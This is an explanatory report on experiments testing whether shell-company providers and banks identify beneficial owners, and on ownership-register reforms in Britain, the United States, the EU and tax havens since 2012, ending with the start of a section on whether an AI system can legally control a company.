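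All three theories were mostly about governments. The researchers applied them to firms and predicted that providers would comply more if a customer told them about the rule, warned of penalties, or appealed to their sense of what is right. They reported the results in three articles. The first, *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013), covered 1,264 firms.

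| Theory | Email | 2013 article | 2015 article | 2017 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial | FATF | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect overall |
| Rationalist | Penalties, or IRS in 2015 | Fewer replies and less compliance | Fewer lax offers, but less compliance | Fewer refusals overall; fewer requests for certified identification in tax havens |
| Constructivist | Norms | Some evidence of more non-compliance | Not tested | No clear effect overall; more refusals in tax havens |

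None of the three predictions held for firms as a whole, and the results changed between articles. In the 2013 article, the penalties email had statistically significant effects on both replies and compliance. In the 2017 article by Allred and colleagues, which covered more firms from the same experiment, both effects were in the same directions but neither was significant. This suggests that the earlier finding was fragile. The evidence that the norms email increased non-compliance also weakened. In the later article, lax offers followed 9.8 percent of norms emails and 8.4 percent of placebo emails, a difference that chance could easily explain.

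The 2013 article also tested whether providers treated American customers differently and found no significant effect on compliance. Zimmerman, however, reports that compliance fell significantly when the researchers posed as Americans, and cites the nine American providers out of 1,722 that asked for proper identification. That figure describes providers located in the United States, but the emails from supposed Americans went to the international sample.

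These results appear to count most against the managerial theory. The 2012 report concludes that ignorance does not cause non-compliance, because providers who learned of the rule were no more likely to follow it. But they learned of it in one sentence from a stranger who wanted to avoid the rule and had no authority to explain it. The theory's supporters have in mind governments that receive training, money and clear guidance. A provider that doubted the stranger, or knew that its own country had no such law, remained about as ignorant as before. The results do show that a customer's reminder is not enough to increase compliance.

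A better defence of the rationalist theory is that the FATF cannot fine a company-formation agent, so a firm that ignored the threat may have judged its risk correctly. The IRS was a more believable enforcer, and firms made fewer lax offers when the email named it. Silence can also be a rational response to a threat, since a firm that never answers a suspicious customer cannot be punished for selling him a company. In tax havens, where regulators could revoke a provider's licence, more providers failed to reply after the penalties email. This fits the rationalist reading, even though the researchers' main measure counted it as a fall in compliance.

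The constructivist theory got little support beyond the refusals in tax havens. The emails were again a poor test, because people absorb norms over years from colleagues and professional bodies, and a customer who praises honesty while asking for a favour is unlikely to change them. The emails could measure how a firm responds to a customer's words, but not how it would respond to an inspector's visit or the loss of its licence.

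## Can an anonymous company get a bank account?

Some can, but banks usually don't reply to a company that asks by email. Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed a dozen companies and sought accounts for them from about 5,000 banks and 7,000 providers. Banks answered fewer than a quarter of the emails. They treated companies from countries linked with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion only slightly differently from harmless-looking ones, and a larger stated turnover made no detectable difference.

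### What an account adds

A shell company is useful even without a bank account because it can hold property. Findley, Nielson and Sharman write in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia* (2022) that oligarchs seldom register yachts, mansions or private jets in their own names and use shell companies instead. A shell company can also own another company. A bank that opens an account for the second company then has to find out who owns the first.

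Cash is bulky and conspicuous, so anyone who wants to send large sums abroad eventually needs a bank account. If the bank doesn't know who owns the company, payments through the account become what Sharman called "effectively untraceable".

The bank is a second check on the owner's identity. In Sharman's first test, most of the lax providers wanted certified documents when he also asked for a bank account. Banks also have more to lose than providers, since regulators have fined some of the largest banks billions of dollars for helping customers launder money or evade sanctions.

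The bank's check on a company's owner is not always separate from the provider's. Providers often arrange accounts for the companies they sell, and some banks order companies for their own clients. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) cites a count of 15,600 shell companies that banks bought directly from Mossack Fonseca, the firm at the centre of the Panama Papers. In such cases the bank and the provider may each assume that the other has checked the owner.

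### Real companies and true statements

Because lying to a bank in writing can be fraud, the researchers formed real companies instead of approaching banks as the invented consultants they had used in 2011. The finished study, *Banking bad?* by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, appeared in the American Journal of Political Science, online in 2024 and in print in 2025. Their 2021 conference draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism*, describes the design in detail.

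Research assistants wrote the emails under their real names, as representatives of a consultancy. Its owner was one of the three professors, and the company advised on topics he had really worked on. The assistants said the company wanted to send and receive international transfers, then asked what an account would cost, how long it would take and which documents the bank needed. The company's stated turnover was more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million over five years. These figures were also true, because they came from the professors' research projects.

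The researchers did not tell the banks about the study, but they intended to open some accounts, so a bank that replied might have gained a customer. They also dropped the offer to pay extra, which some countries' banking laws prohibit. They were less strict with providers. The 2020 plan allowed invented names in some requests for a company and an account together.

They signalled risk mainly through the country in which they had formed the company:

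| Intended signal | Where the company was formed |
|---|---|
| Low risk (the placebo) | Australia, New Zealand |
| Major financial power | United Kingdom, Delaware, California |
| Tax haven | British Virgin Islands, Seychelles |
| Corruption | Papua New Guinea, Bangladesh |
| Terrorist financing | Pakistan, and a trust |

They also wrote five optional passages. Four each mentioned one topic: the rule on identifying owners, penalties, the value of a good reputation, or enforcement by the country's central bank. The fifth said the owner would not disclose his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance. A computer can include or omit each passage independently, which gives 32 versions. Half of all emails had none of the passages.

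The researchers again found providers through web searches, but they had a much better list of banks. SWIFT, which runs the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, keeps a directory of about 34,000 banks, subsidiaries and branches. The researchers emailed every head office in the directory whose address they could find, as well as a random sample of branches. Each bank got three emails, at least three months apart.

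Keeping to the truth weakened the experiment, however. The companies belonged to a professor with a record of legitimate projects, so a bank that looked past the country of registration would have found little to worry about. The terrorism signal was especially hard to interpret. After more than two years the Pakistani company still did not legally exist, and the assistants told the banks so. A bank might well have refused it an account for that reason, without considering terrorism.

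### How banks and providers replied

Banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails, a response rate of 22.7 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers had asked every bank a harmless question about whether it served international customers, and about 75 percent had not replied. Most of the banks that failed to reply during the experiment were therefore probably not reacting to the companies seeking accounts. The researchers also telephoned 95 of the banks that had not replied, and more than three-quarters were unreachable.

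The next table gives a rough breakdown. The bank figures are preliminary counts from the first of the three rounds, in which 173 banks asked for photo identification of the owner and 328 were willing to open an account but did not ask for it. The provider figures come from the 2022 paper by Findley and colleagues, which pools 18,710 emails. Of these, 5,400 were requests for a company only, which leaves about 13,300 requests for an account.

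| Outcome | Banks, first round | Providers asked for an account |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | about 80% | about 71% |
| Refused | about 10% | about 15% |
| Asked for the owner's photo identification | 3.5% | about 8% |
| Willing, but did not ask for it | 6.6% | about 6% |

The last provider figure is uncertain because the 2022 paper reports fewer non-compliant replies in its text than in its table. The count in the text would make the figure about 2 percent.

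On these numbers, only about a third of the banks willing to open an account asked for the owner's identification. That looks worse than the providers' record in the worldwide experiment, but the banks faced a harder test. In 2011 the customer was asking for himself, so almost any request for his passport counted as at least partly compliant. In the bank experiment a representative wrote on the owner's behalf, and a bank that asked only for the representative's passport counted as non-compliant. Findley and colleagues report in the 2021 draft that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify the owner's. If that share also held in the first round, nearly 90 of the 328 non-compliant banks had asked for someone's identity documents.

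Asking for the wrong person's passport is still a serious failure, because a nominee director can supply a genuine one that leads the police only to somebody like the Auckland woman in the arms case. But it calls for a different remedy from asking for nothing. Banks were used to collecting identity documents and often collected them from the director or whoever would sign for the account.

The researchers took the FATF's full standard to require certified documents for the owner, the director and the signatory, as well as papers proving that the company exists. Perhaps one bank in a thousand complied. The researchers thought this standard too demanding and relaxed their definition of compliance to require only a plain copy of the owner's photo identification.

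In the first round, banks' responses also seemed to vary by location. Banks in tax havens answered about 30 percent of emails, compared with about 18 percent elsewhere. Banks in rich countries refused most often, while those in developing countries were the most likely to offer an account without identifying the owner.

### Risk and reward

Banks appear more responsive to risk in the published findings than in the early reports. According to the abstract in *Replication Data for*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, banks were "moderately responsive to risk – though not reward", and the effects were small. The 2021 draft called banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, an account by the journalists behind the Panama Papers, relied on that draft and reported that risk made "almost no difference". The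 published wording deserves more weight because it is based on the final analysis.

Banks reacted most to the demand for secrecy and to the Pakistani company and the trust. The draft reports that in both cases more banks ignored or refused the request and fewer made an offer of any kind, but it also says, inconsistently, that the level of compliance did not change. Either way, the banks that reacted mostly turned the customer away instead of asking for more proof. This keeps some criminals out, but it also denies accounts to honest customers, such as a legitimate Pakistani exporter.

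Surprisingly, banks asked for owners' identification less often when a company was from the British Virgin Islands or the Seychelles than when it was from Australia or New Zealand. The researchers doubted that this was because banks trusted the checks that tax havens already make, or because they were helping secretive customers on purpose.

Providers reacted even less than banks, according to the draft. The terrorism signal led more of them not to reply but did not clearly change anything else. But providers were less likely to make a non-compliant offer when the company came from Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh, or when the email demanded secrecy or mentioned the rule on identifying owners.

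The experiment measured the effect of claimed turnover on reply rates fairly precisely. The largest turnover was 60 times the smallest, and each amount appeared in thousands of emails. If the researchers split the emails evenly, chance alone would typically make the reply rates for two of the amounts differ by about 0.8 percentage points, so the experiment would probably have detected a true difference of 2.5 points. But even the largest turnover, $30 million over five years, is only $6 million a year, which may not interest a large bank, and a stranger's claim about turnover is hard to check. The experiment cannot show how a bank would treat a customer who arrived with a large deposit.

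### What scholars expected

Before analysing the results, the researchers described the experiment to 116 scholars of international political economy and asked them to predict the outcomes. The scholars expected risk to matter far more often and far more strongly than it did. Without their forecasts, a finding of "no effect" could easily seem obvious in hindsight. The forecasts also suggest that experts thought the risk-based approach was working roughly as designed.

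The published study compares three explanations. In the first, which resembles the scholars' forecasts, a bank weighs the likely cost of a customer against the likely profit. Such a bank should avoid the Pakistani company and welcome the one with $30 million. The small effects of risk and the lack of any effect of money count against this explanation. The result on money also counts against the cynical version, in which banks ignore the rules out of greed, since greedy banks would have preferred the richer company.

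The second explanation comes from behavioural economics, which studies how shortcuts and biases lead people away from careful calculation. A bank clerk might, for instance, overreact to a country associated with terrorism. This explanation fitted some of the researchers' results but sometimes predicted larger effects than they observed.

Findley and colleagues lean towards the third explanation, organisational routine. A large bank writes manuals, checklists and template replies so that its staff will all handle a request in the same way. Staff may then treat a company from Bangladesh exactly as they would one from New Zealand. Many replies did read like templates, and asking every applicant for a passport is easier to turn into a routine than working out who really controls a company. The researchers also quote the FATF's president, who complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance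 officers "take a basic tick-box approach".

This explanation fits the banks fairly well, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In the 2020 plan, Findley and colleagues expected routines to make banks more sensitive to a company's country, because checklists include country risk, and to make them ignore only the added passages. In the 2021 draft, they instead treated insensitivity to both as the sign of routine. Since the theory could fit either response to country risk, observing one of them gives it little support. They also predicted in the draft that providers would react to risk more than banks did, because providers are small and informal, but providers reacted less. A cost-benefit explanation fits that result better, since regulators rarely punish providers.

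Even if routine leads providers to overlook a risk, a related experiment suggests they can react sharply once it gets enough public attention. Between November 2019 and December 2020, the researchers emailed providers to request companies and bank accounts, using the names of six Russian officials under sanctions with only the middle initial changed. A quick web search would have revealed the sanctions. In countries that had imposed them, 4.2 percent of these emails led to a non-compliant offer, compared with 4.1 percent of emails from harmless names. Requests for accounts showed no significant difference on any outcome. When the researchers tried again in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, providers were far less likely to answer emails from the sanctioned names, although the relevant law had not changed. The drop was larger in countries that had imposed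 the sanctions.

### Asking everyone, and asking more of some

Accounts of the experiment tend to merge two separate questions, whether banks identify their customers and whether they ask more of risky ones. If a bank demanded a certified passport from every owner, the police could trace all its customers, even though the bank would look completely insensitive to risk. A bank that refused every Pakistani company and asked Australian ones for nothing would look sensitive to risk, but a criminal could still open an account there using an Australian company.

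The replies point to a clear weakness in identification, because many banks were willing to proceed without establishing who the owner was. The evidence on whether banks scrutinized risky customers more closely is less complete. The experiment coded a reply as compliant if the bank asked for the owner's photo identification, regardless of what else it asked. A bank that also asked the Bangladeshi company where its money came from, but didn't ask the New Zealand one, got the same code for both replies. The experiment could therefore detect a bank that dropped a risky customer or began asking for a passport, but not one that added further questions to a passport request.

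Britain's financial regulator surveyed banks in 2011, in more depth than an email experiment allows. A third of the banks did not establish the real owner of corporate accounts even where the risk of money laundering was very high. More than half failed to carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers, and some excused this by describing the customer as "very nice". Sharman, Prelec and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Crime Submission*, likewise argue that banks do not apply the risk-based approach properly to high-risk clients. These findings make it less likely that banks were doing much careful scrutiny that the emails did not detect.

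Like the worldwide experiment, however, this one covers only the opening exchange. A bank's compliance department may still reject an application that a salesperson has welcomed. The researchers planned to test this by opening some accounts and sending money between them. They also planned to have a former white-collar crime investigator approach firms in person in seven financial centres, but their published results come from the emails.

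Emailing a bank also can't show what it would do once money starts to move. A bank that knows too little about an owner may still notice that a new consultancy receives $2 million and sends it abroad the same afternoon. It can then block the payment or report it to the authorities. Many countries forbid banks to tell customers about such reports, so a bank could have reported one of the researchers' companies while sending a friendly reply. In March 2018, before the full study began, the researchers allowed for this possibility by explaining their plans to the US Treasury unit that receives such reports.

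## Has it become harder to form an anonymous company since 2012?

Forming an anonymous company had not become harder by 2021, judging by the only repeat of the worldwide experiment. In 2020 and 2021, 10 percent of the researchers' emails led to an offer to set up a company without identification, compared with 8.7 percent a decade earlier. Britain has since begun to check the identity of company directors and owners. The United States launched a national register of owners in 2024 but exempted more than 99.9 percent of companies from it the next year. Nobody appears to have published a mystery-shopping test of either change.

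### The repeat of 2020 and 2021

Findley and colleagues published the second round in a 2022 paper, which covers emails sent up to October 2021. The emails followed the design of the first round, but a more thorough search found more than 6,000 providers, up from nearly 3,800. The researchers reserved many of these providers for the study of bank accounts and sent about 5,400 emails requesting only a company.

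| Outcome, as a share of all emails | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for none | 8.7% | 10% |

The Dodgy Shopping Count fell from about 11 to 10. If every email were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 100 tries. But the figures for the second round add up to 101.1 percent, which is more than rounding can explain, so at least one is wrong. An error of that size could account for most of the rise in lax offers. Findley and colleagues write that the differences may be too small to carry much weight.

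The fall in requests for certified identification is too large to be due to chance or a small error in the table. But a dishonest customer willing to send a false scan had about as much trouble as before, because in both rounds about 19 percent of emails led to an offer that required no identification or only an uncertified copy. Refusals rose by about as much as requests for certified identification fell, so honest customers with notarised passports found fewer providers willing to deal with them.

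A bigger difficulty is that the two rounds of emails went to different lists of firms. Neither list was complete or random, and the more thorough search may have brought in more firms that serve only local customers and never answer foreigners. Some providers from the first round, including Mossack Fonseca, had closed, and others had opened. The averages could therefore have changed even if every surviving firm treated customers as it had in 2011.

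The overall rate of requests for certified identification could have fallen without any firm changing its behaviour if, for example, the second list contained more American firms. In the first round, about 42 percent of emails went to American providers, which asked for certified identification in reply to only 0.3 percent of them, compared with about 16 percent for providers elsewhere. At these rates, the overall figure would have dropped to 5.6 percent if two-thirds of the second-round emails had gone to American providers.

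That can't be the whole explanation, because American providers also ignored far more emails. A list with enough of them to explain the drop in compliance would have raised the no-reply share to about 68 percent, and it hardly moved. But other changes in the mix of firms could have lowered compliance without noticeably changing the no-reply share. The best remedy would be to compare only firms that were on both lists, but the researchers had destroyed the records that identified firms in the first round.

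RIFF, the index of laws against illicit finance, shows what Findley and colleagues call a "big bang" of new rules on beneficial ownership in 2012 and 2013, while the FATF was revising its standards. By 2015, even the countries with the weakest laws scored better than most of the top-scoring countries had in 1990. One round of emails came before these reforms and the other after, so comparing them might serve as a crude test of the reforms' effect, though the researchers call this guesswork.

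They conclude that the emails show no practical improvement, and that an untraceable company may even have become easier to buy. The first claim is much better supported than the second. The laws may still have had an effect, because many of the offshore reforms came before the first round, and nobody knows what providers would have done without the later ones.

No newer worldwide test seems to have been published. The most recent published emails of this kind were sent in May 2022 to test how providers reacted to the names of sanctioned Russians. All the reforms of the past three years came later, so their effect on providers has to be inferred from what the laws require.

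### Declared owners, verified identities and verified control

In the main reform of the 2010s, governments, led by Britain and the European Union, set up public registers of beneficial owners. The experiment could not detect this change, because a reply from a provider that asked for no documents counted as non-compliant even if the customer then entered his true name on a register and the police could find him.

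This probably distorted the results very little, because the registers required no proof. Findley and colleagues found a Mr XXXXXX on the British register, along with a Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". They leave open whether the mismatch is a fault in their design, in the registers or in both. Where customers are dishonest, the fault is mostly in the registers, since a person who would lie to a provider would also lie on an online form. A false entry gives the police an offence to charge once they have found the culprit, but it doesn't help them find him.

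Registers differ in how thoroughly the names on them have been checked. A declared owner is only a name that somebody entered. A verified identity means someone has checked that the named person exists and is the one making the statement. Verified control means someone has also checked that this person makes the company's decisions or takes its profits.

SP Trading, the shell company involved in the 2009 arms flight, had a nominee director who would have passed an identity check. The check might have made an official suspicious by linking her to her many other companies, but it would not have led to the two Ukrainian owners.

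The FATF's revised Recommendation 24, adopted in March 2022, requires governments to have a public body hold owners' names or use another mechanism that works as well. Companies must also keep the names themselves. The FATF's notes define information as accurate if somebody has used reliable, independent sources to verify both the owner's identity and the owner's status as owner. The revision also bans new bearer shares and requires nominees to disclose that they are nominees.

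However, the standard allows the amount of checking to vary with the risk, so a government can comply without investigating who controls every company. A mystery shopper would notice the revision only in a country that required providers or registries to follow it.

### Britain's identity checks

Britain banned bearer shares in 2015, so nobody could now buy the kind of English company Sharman bought. In 2016 it opened its register of people with significant control, the British term for beneficial owners. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines them broadly to include anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove its directors, or otherwise influences its key decisions, even without owning any of it.

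For years Companies House, the British company registry, had little power to question what people filed. A 2023 law changed its role. Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024), a timetable that the registry has updated since, explains that from 4 March 2024 it could query new information and start removing false entries. Compulsory identity checks began on 18 November 2025 and are arriving in stages:

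| Who | When the check applies |
|---|---|
| Director of a new company | Before the company can come into existence |
| Owner or controller of a new company | Within 14 days of its formation |
| Director of an existing company | With the first yearly confirmation of the company's details due after 18 November 2025 |
| Companies that serve as directors, officers of companies that control other companies, and limited partnerships | Not in the first stage |
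| People and firms that file papers for others | November 2027 at the earliest |

Most people verify their identity for free through the government's online login service. According to Companies House (2025), this usually takes minutes and relies on a passport, a driving licence or answers to security questions. Each person then gets a code to use for every role in every company. The code makes it easier to spot disqualified directors and to link many directorships to one person, which helps against nominees who sign for dozens of companies.

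This is the first British reform that would clearly change the outcome of a mystery shopper's order. A customer who wanted to be the director of a new British company would now have to prove his identity before the company could be formed, regardless of how the provider assessed him. A mystery shopper posing as an invented consultant could not complete the purchase under the invented name.

Providers' replies might look much the same as before, however. A provider that expects Companies House to check the customer has less reason to ask for a passport itself. If it asked for no documents and sent the customer to the government's website, its reply would probably count as non-compliant under the 2011 coding rules, even though somebody would check the customer's identity before the sale went through. A new experiment would need a separate code for such replies. Otherwise, British providers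 could seem to have become laxer because Companies House had begun checking identities.

Identity verification doesn't establish who controls a company. A director's code shows that a real person accepted the post, and an owner's code shows that a real person claims to own or control the company, but either person could still be acting for somebody else. The owner's check can also come up to two weeks after the company is formed, although an earlier passage in the registry's timetable had promised checks on both directors and owners "at the point of incorporation".

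The checks at Companies House apply only to British companies, so they don't cover foreign companies that British providers sell. For those sales, the provider's duty to know its customer still matters, as do the rules of the country where the company is formed.

### What the British checks have achieved so far

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), published on the first anniversary of the identity checks, reports that about 90 percent of live companies had complied and that people had completed checks for more than 12 million appointments. An appointment is one role in one company, so a person with ten directorships counts ten times. In its timetable, the registry had estimated that over 7 million people would need a check.

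Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives more exact figures for 11 November: 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements, and another 11.4 percent were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. These averages are weak evidence about anonymous companies, because a person who formed a company to commit fraud has more reason than most to skip the check. Such companies may be concentrated among the roughly 12 percent that had not met the requirements.

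The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, or roughly six for every 1,000 verified appointments, and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners or controllers. The corrections total doesn't separate spelling mistakes from false names, so it doesn't show how many hidden owners the checks revealed. Companies House also cites an estimate that a fully verified register would be worth an extra £210 million to £400 million a year to its users, but this is a forecast and doesn't measure any fall in crime.

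Enforcement has begun. Companies House first sends reminders and can then turn to fines, prosecution or a referral to the Insolvency Service, which investigates misconduct by directors. Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the agency's first prosecutions over the identity checks in September. Some of the referrals have since led to court fines and disqualifications. Companies House also plans to mark the public entry of anyone who misses the deadline, which would at least warn banks and trading partners.

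Since March 2025, providers that already have an anti-money-laundering supervisor in Britain have also been able to register as Authorised Corporate Service Providers, which lets them verify their own clients and report the result to the registry. Companies House's *Fit and proper criteria for Authorised Corporate Service Providers* (2026) explains how the registrar decides whether a firm is suitable. Registration was due to become compulsory for firms that file papers for others, but ICAEW (2026), the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reports that the government has delayed this until November 2027 at the earliest.

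The British register still relies partly on providers, as the older system did. When a provider carries out the check, the registry depends on a firm paid by the person it is checking. The new arrangement is still stronger than the one Sharman tested, because the firm must put its name to the check and can lose its registration. A mystery-shopping test could measure well whether this makes careless firms more careful, since researchers could approach registered providers before and after inspections.

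### The rise and fall of the American register

The United States passed a much more far-reaching law, then scaled it back. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021. It required the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury unit that collects reports of suspicious payments, to set up a national register open to law enforcement but not to the public.

The lawyers Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz trace the history of the reporting rule in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Reporting started on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. Courts issued nationwide injunctions against the rule in late 2024 and early 2025. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies and citizens, and on 26 March FinCEN exempted them through an interim rule. Only companies formed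 abroad and registered to do business in the United States still had to report.

FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It will also delete the information Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies no longer have to name their American owners either, so a foreign company owned entirely by Americans files a report that lists no owners.

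Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* cites FinCEN's estimate that about 28,000 foreign companies must still report their beneficial owners to the US register, less than one in 1,000 of the number originally covered. About 15,000 of them, more than half, had not filed by the end of 2025.

Even at its broadest, the register would have had only a limited effect on a mystery shopper. The act required a company to report its owners after it was formed, but did not require the provider to ask for a passport before selling the company. In 2024, an American firm might have told a shopper that he would have to report to FinCEN, but a firm that didn't mention identification broke no new rule. A separate bill, the ENABLERS Act, would have extended Know Your Customer duties to providers, but Congress did not pass it in 2022.

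A real criminal would have faced a harder choice than the shopper. Owners had to submit an identity document, such as a passport or driving licence, and new companies had to name the people who filed their formation papers. Those people might well have worked for the provider, and investigators could have questioned them. But the owner supplied the information himself, and the act did not require anyone to check whether he controlled the company. In the terms used above, the register held declared owners with some evidence of identity.

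Nobody measured what difference this made. Congress passed the act during the second round of emails, but reporting began three years later, so that round could not have detected an effect. The wide version of the reporting requirement then lasted less than 15 months, interrupted by injunctions. American providers now have about the same federal duties as in 2011 towards a customer who wants only a company.

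### The argument over the exemption

The Treasury defends the exemption mainly on cost. Aschettino reports FinCEN's estimate that the full rule would have cost businesses $21.7 billion in the first year and about $3.3 billion a year after that. This is about $660 for each of 33 million companies in the first year and $100 in each later year. The Treasury also argues that the overwhelming majority of these companies are honest small businesses, that foreign companies pose the greater risk, and that investigators can get owners' names from banks or by subpoena. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the exemption would spare law-abiding owners a burden "without compromising our national security".

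Opponents also object to the act on principle. In June 2026 more than two dozen Republican state attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to it. They complained that the law "takes a major swipe at the States' traditional authority" over companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). The West Virginia Attorney General's Office had earlier made the same case in *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*, presenting the challenge as a way to restore states' rights and protect small firms.

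A small-business association wanted the court to strike the act down because it feared a future administration might apply it to American companies again, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. In October 2026 the court declined to hear two challenges, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reported. The refusal did not settle whether the act is constitutional, but it left the act in force, so a later Treasury secretary could try to widen the reporting rule again.

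A lawsuit to overturn the exemption is now before a federal court in Oregon. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia filed it on 27 October 2026, though some press reports counted 21 states and the District. Their main argument, as quoted in Singh (2026), *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*, is that the "executive branch cannot repeal a law by rulemaking."

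The act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a "class of entities". According to the Federal Register (2025), the secretary must find that reports from that class would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" against money laundering and other crimes. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must also agree in writing, and both did. The dispute is over whether a power to make exceptions can cover more than 99.9 percent of the companies that Congress meant to include. The states could win on that point without showing that the register had ever helped catch anyone.

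They also say that it would have helped. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice, the state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says the exemption has given "a green light to all sorts of criminals" and hurts state investigators who trace money. Critics had also written to FinCEN that foreigners could escape the remaining duty by using American companies instead of foreign ones.

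The mystery-shopping experiments bear most directly on that last criticism. The Treasury kept the duty for foreign companies because it considers foreign criminals the greater danger, but the exemption depends on where a company was formed, not where its owner lives. In the worldwide experiment, nearly all the customers who wrote to American providers posed as foreigners, and the companies on offer included American ones. These were much the same kind of customers that the critics have in mind, and many providers were willing to serve them without identification.

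The Treasury's weakest claim is that other tools are good enough. A subpoena cannot produce a name that the provider never had to record. Bank checks support the claim better, because a separate 2016 rule requires American banks to collect owners' names when a company opens an account. Bisanz and colleagues note that the August 2026 rule left this duty in place. But FinCEN must also revise the bank rule and has not yet proposed how. In the bank experiment, many banks willing to open an account did not ask for the owner's identification, although the published figures are worldwide and do not show how American banks did. A company that owns a house or another company may also never need an American account.

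The states' practical case also has a weakness, because a register that relies on owners to report themselves will collect most of its names from honest people, while the criminals it is meant to expose have the strongest reason to lie or not to file. Such a register can still help the police, because false and missing reports are offences and criminals make mistakes. But making providers check identity is a more direct way to stop anonymous companies from being formed, and neither the original rule nor the lawsuit would lead to those checks.

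The exemption stands for now. *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, a summary by the American law firm Sidley, reports that the states have asked the court to halt the deletion of old reports while the case continues, partly because they say it would break federal record-keeping rules. It was unclear whether FinCEN had already started deleting them. If FinCEN deletes the reports and the states then win, it would have to collect millions of them again.

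### New York

States could fill the gap themselves, and New York tried to with its LLC (limited liability company) Transparency Act. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, describes the act as the first of its kind. According to Greendyk, the governor signed it in December 2023, and it was to take effect on 1 January 2026.

The act took effect on that date, but it covers far fewer companies than its sponsors intended. It borrowed its definitions from the federal law, so when FinCEN exempted American companies, most of the companies the act was meant to cover became exempt too. State legislators passed amendments to bring them back, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the amendments in December 2025. In practice, the act now applies only to limited liability companies formed abroad that register to do business in New York, so a mystery shopper asking for a New York company would notice no difference.

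The episode also weakens the argument that the states can be left to regulate companies on their own. They have the authority, but they still compete for registrations, and the federal register was meant to end that competition by applying the same rule everywhere.

### The European Union

The European Union kept its registers of company owners but limited who can read them. A 2018 directive had required member states to open the registers to the general public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case from Luxembourg, because it interfered too much with owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Several countries then closed their registers to the public. Police and tax authorities kept their access, so the ruling affected journalists, campaigners and business partners much more than it affected official investigations.

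EU laws adopted in 2024 restored some of this access. People with a legitimate interest in fighting financial crime, including journalists and campaigners, may search the registers, and member states had until July 2026 to make this possible. The laws also require registries, which used to file whatever they received, to check that owners' details are accurate and up to date, and allow them to inspect records at a company's offices. These checks come closer to verifying who controls a company than the British identity check does, but a registry with hundreds of thousands of companies can inspect only a few.

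Rules for providers are in a separate regulation, which is due to apply from July 2027. European providers have long had to identify their customers, under directives that each country wrote into its own law. The regulation will apply the same text directly in every member state and will require nominees to disclose whom they act for. If supervisors enforce the new text equally, a mystery shopper might find smaller differences between European countries than in 2011. The experiments give reason to doubt that equal enforcement will follow automatically, since providers in countries with similar written laws behaved very differently.

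### The tax havens

Most tax havens had less to change, because their providers already asked for identification far more often than providers elsewhere. The main reforms there have changed who else can find out the owner's name. According to Findley and colleagues, outside pressure in the years up to 2015 led offshore governments to share more information with other countries, to abolish bearer shares or place them with a custodian, and to track beneficial owners. From 2017, the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands ran systems that let their authorities look up owners quickly when British police asked.

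The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands have both since tightened their laws. In July 2024, a new Cayman act extended the duty to identify beneficial owners to entities that had been exempt, such as limited partnerships. Since January 2025, the British Virgin Islands has required new companies to file their owners' names with its registrar, with more time for existing companies. Neither register is open to everyone, though both governments have made rules to let some people with a legitimate interest see parts of them.

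Providers in either place would probably still ask a mystery shopper for a certified copy of a passport and proof of address, as they did in 2011. The new laws make it more likely that the copy in the provider's files leads to a name that an investigator in another country can obtain. The emails did not test this. A fair test would need the cooperation of the police, who could send requests about companies whose real owners the researchers already knew and record how often, and how quickly, the right name came back.

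## Can an AI system legally control a company?

The rules described so far assume that every chain of ownership ends in a human. An AI system can already make all of a company's decisions if a human owner lets it. Lawyers disagree about whether it could control a company that has no human owner, and no court appears to have decided this. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that existing statutes allow such control. In May 2026 Argentina's government proposed a law for companies run by AI, but by August it had promised to make someone responsible for them.

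### Owners, no owners, and a form made for AI

"AI-controlled company" can mean three different things. In the simplest case, a human owns the company and lets an AI system run the business. This needs no new law, because an owner may follow any advice, including an AI system's, and may stop following it. The sole owner of an American limited liability company (LLC) can normally rewrite its internal rules at any time and take its money, so the system keeps its power only as long as the owner cooperates.

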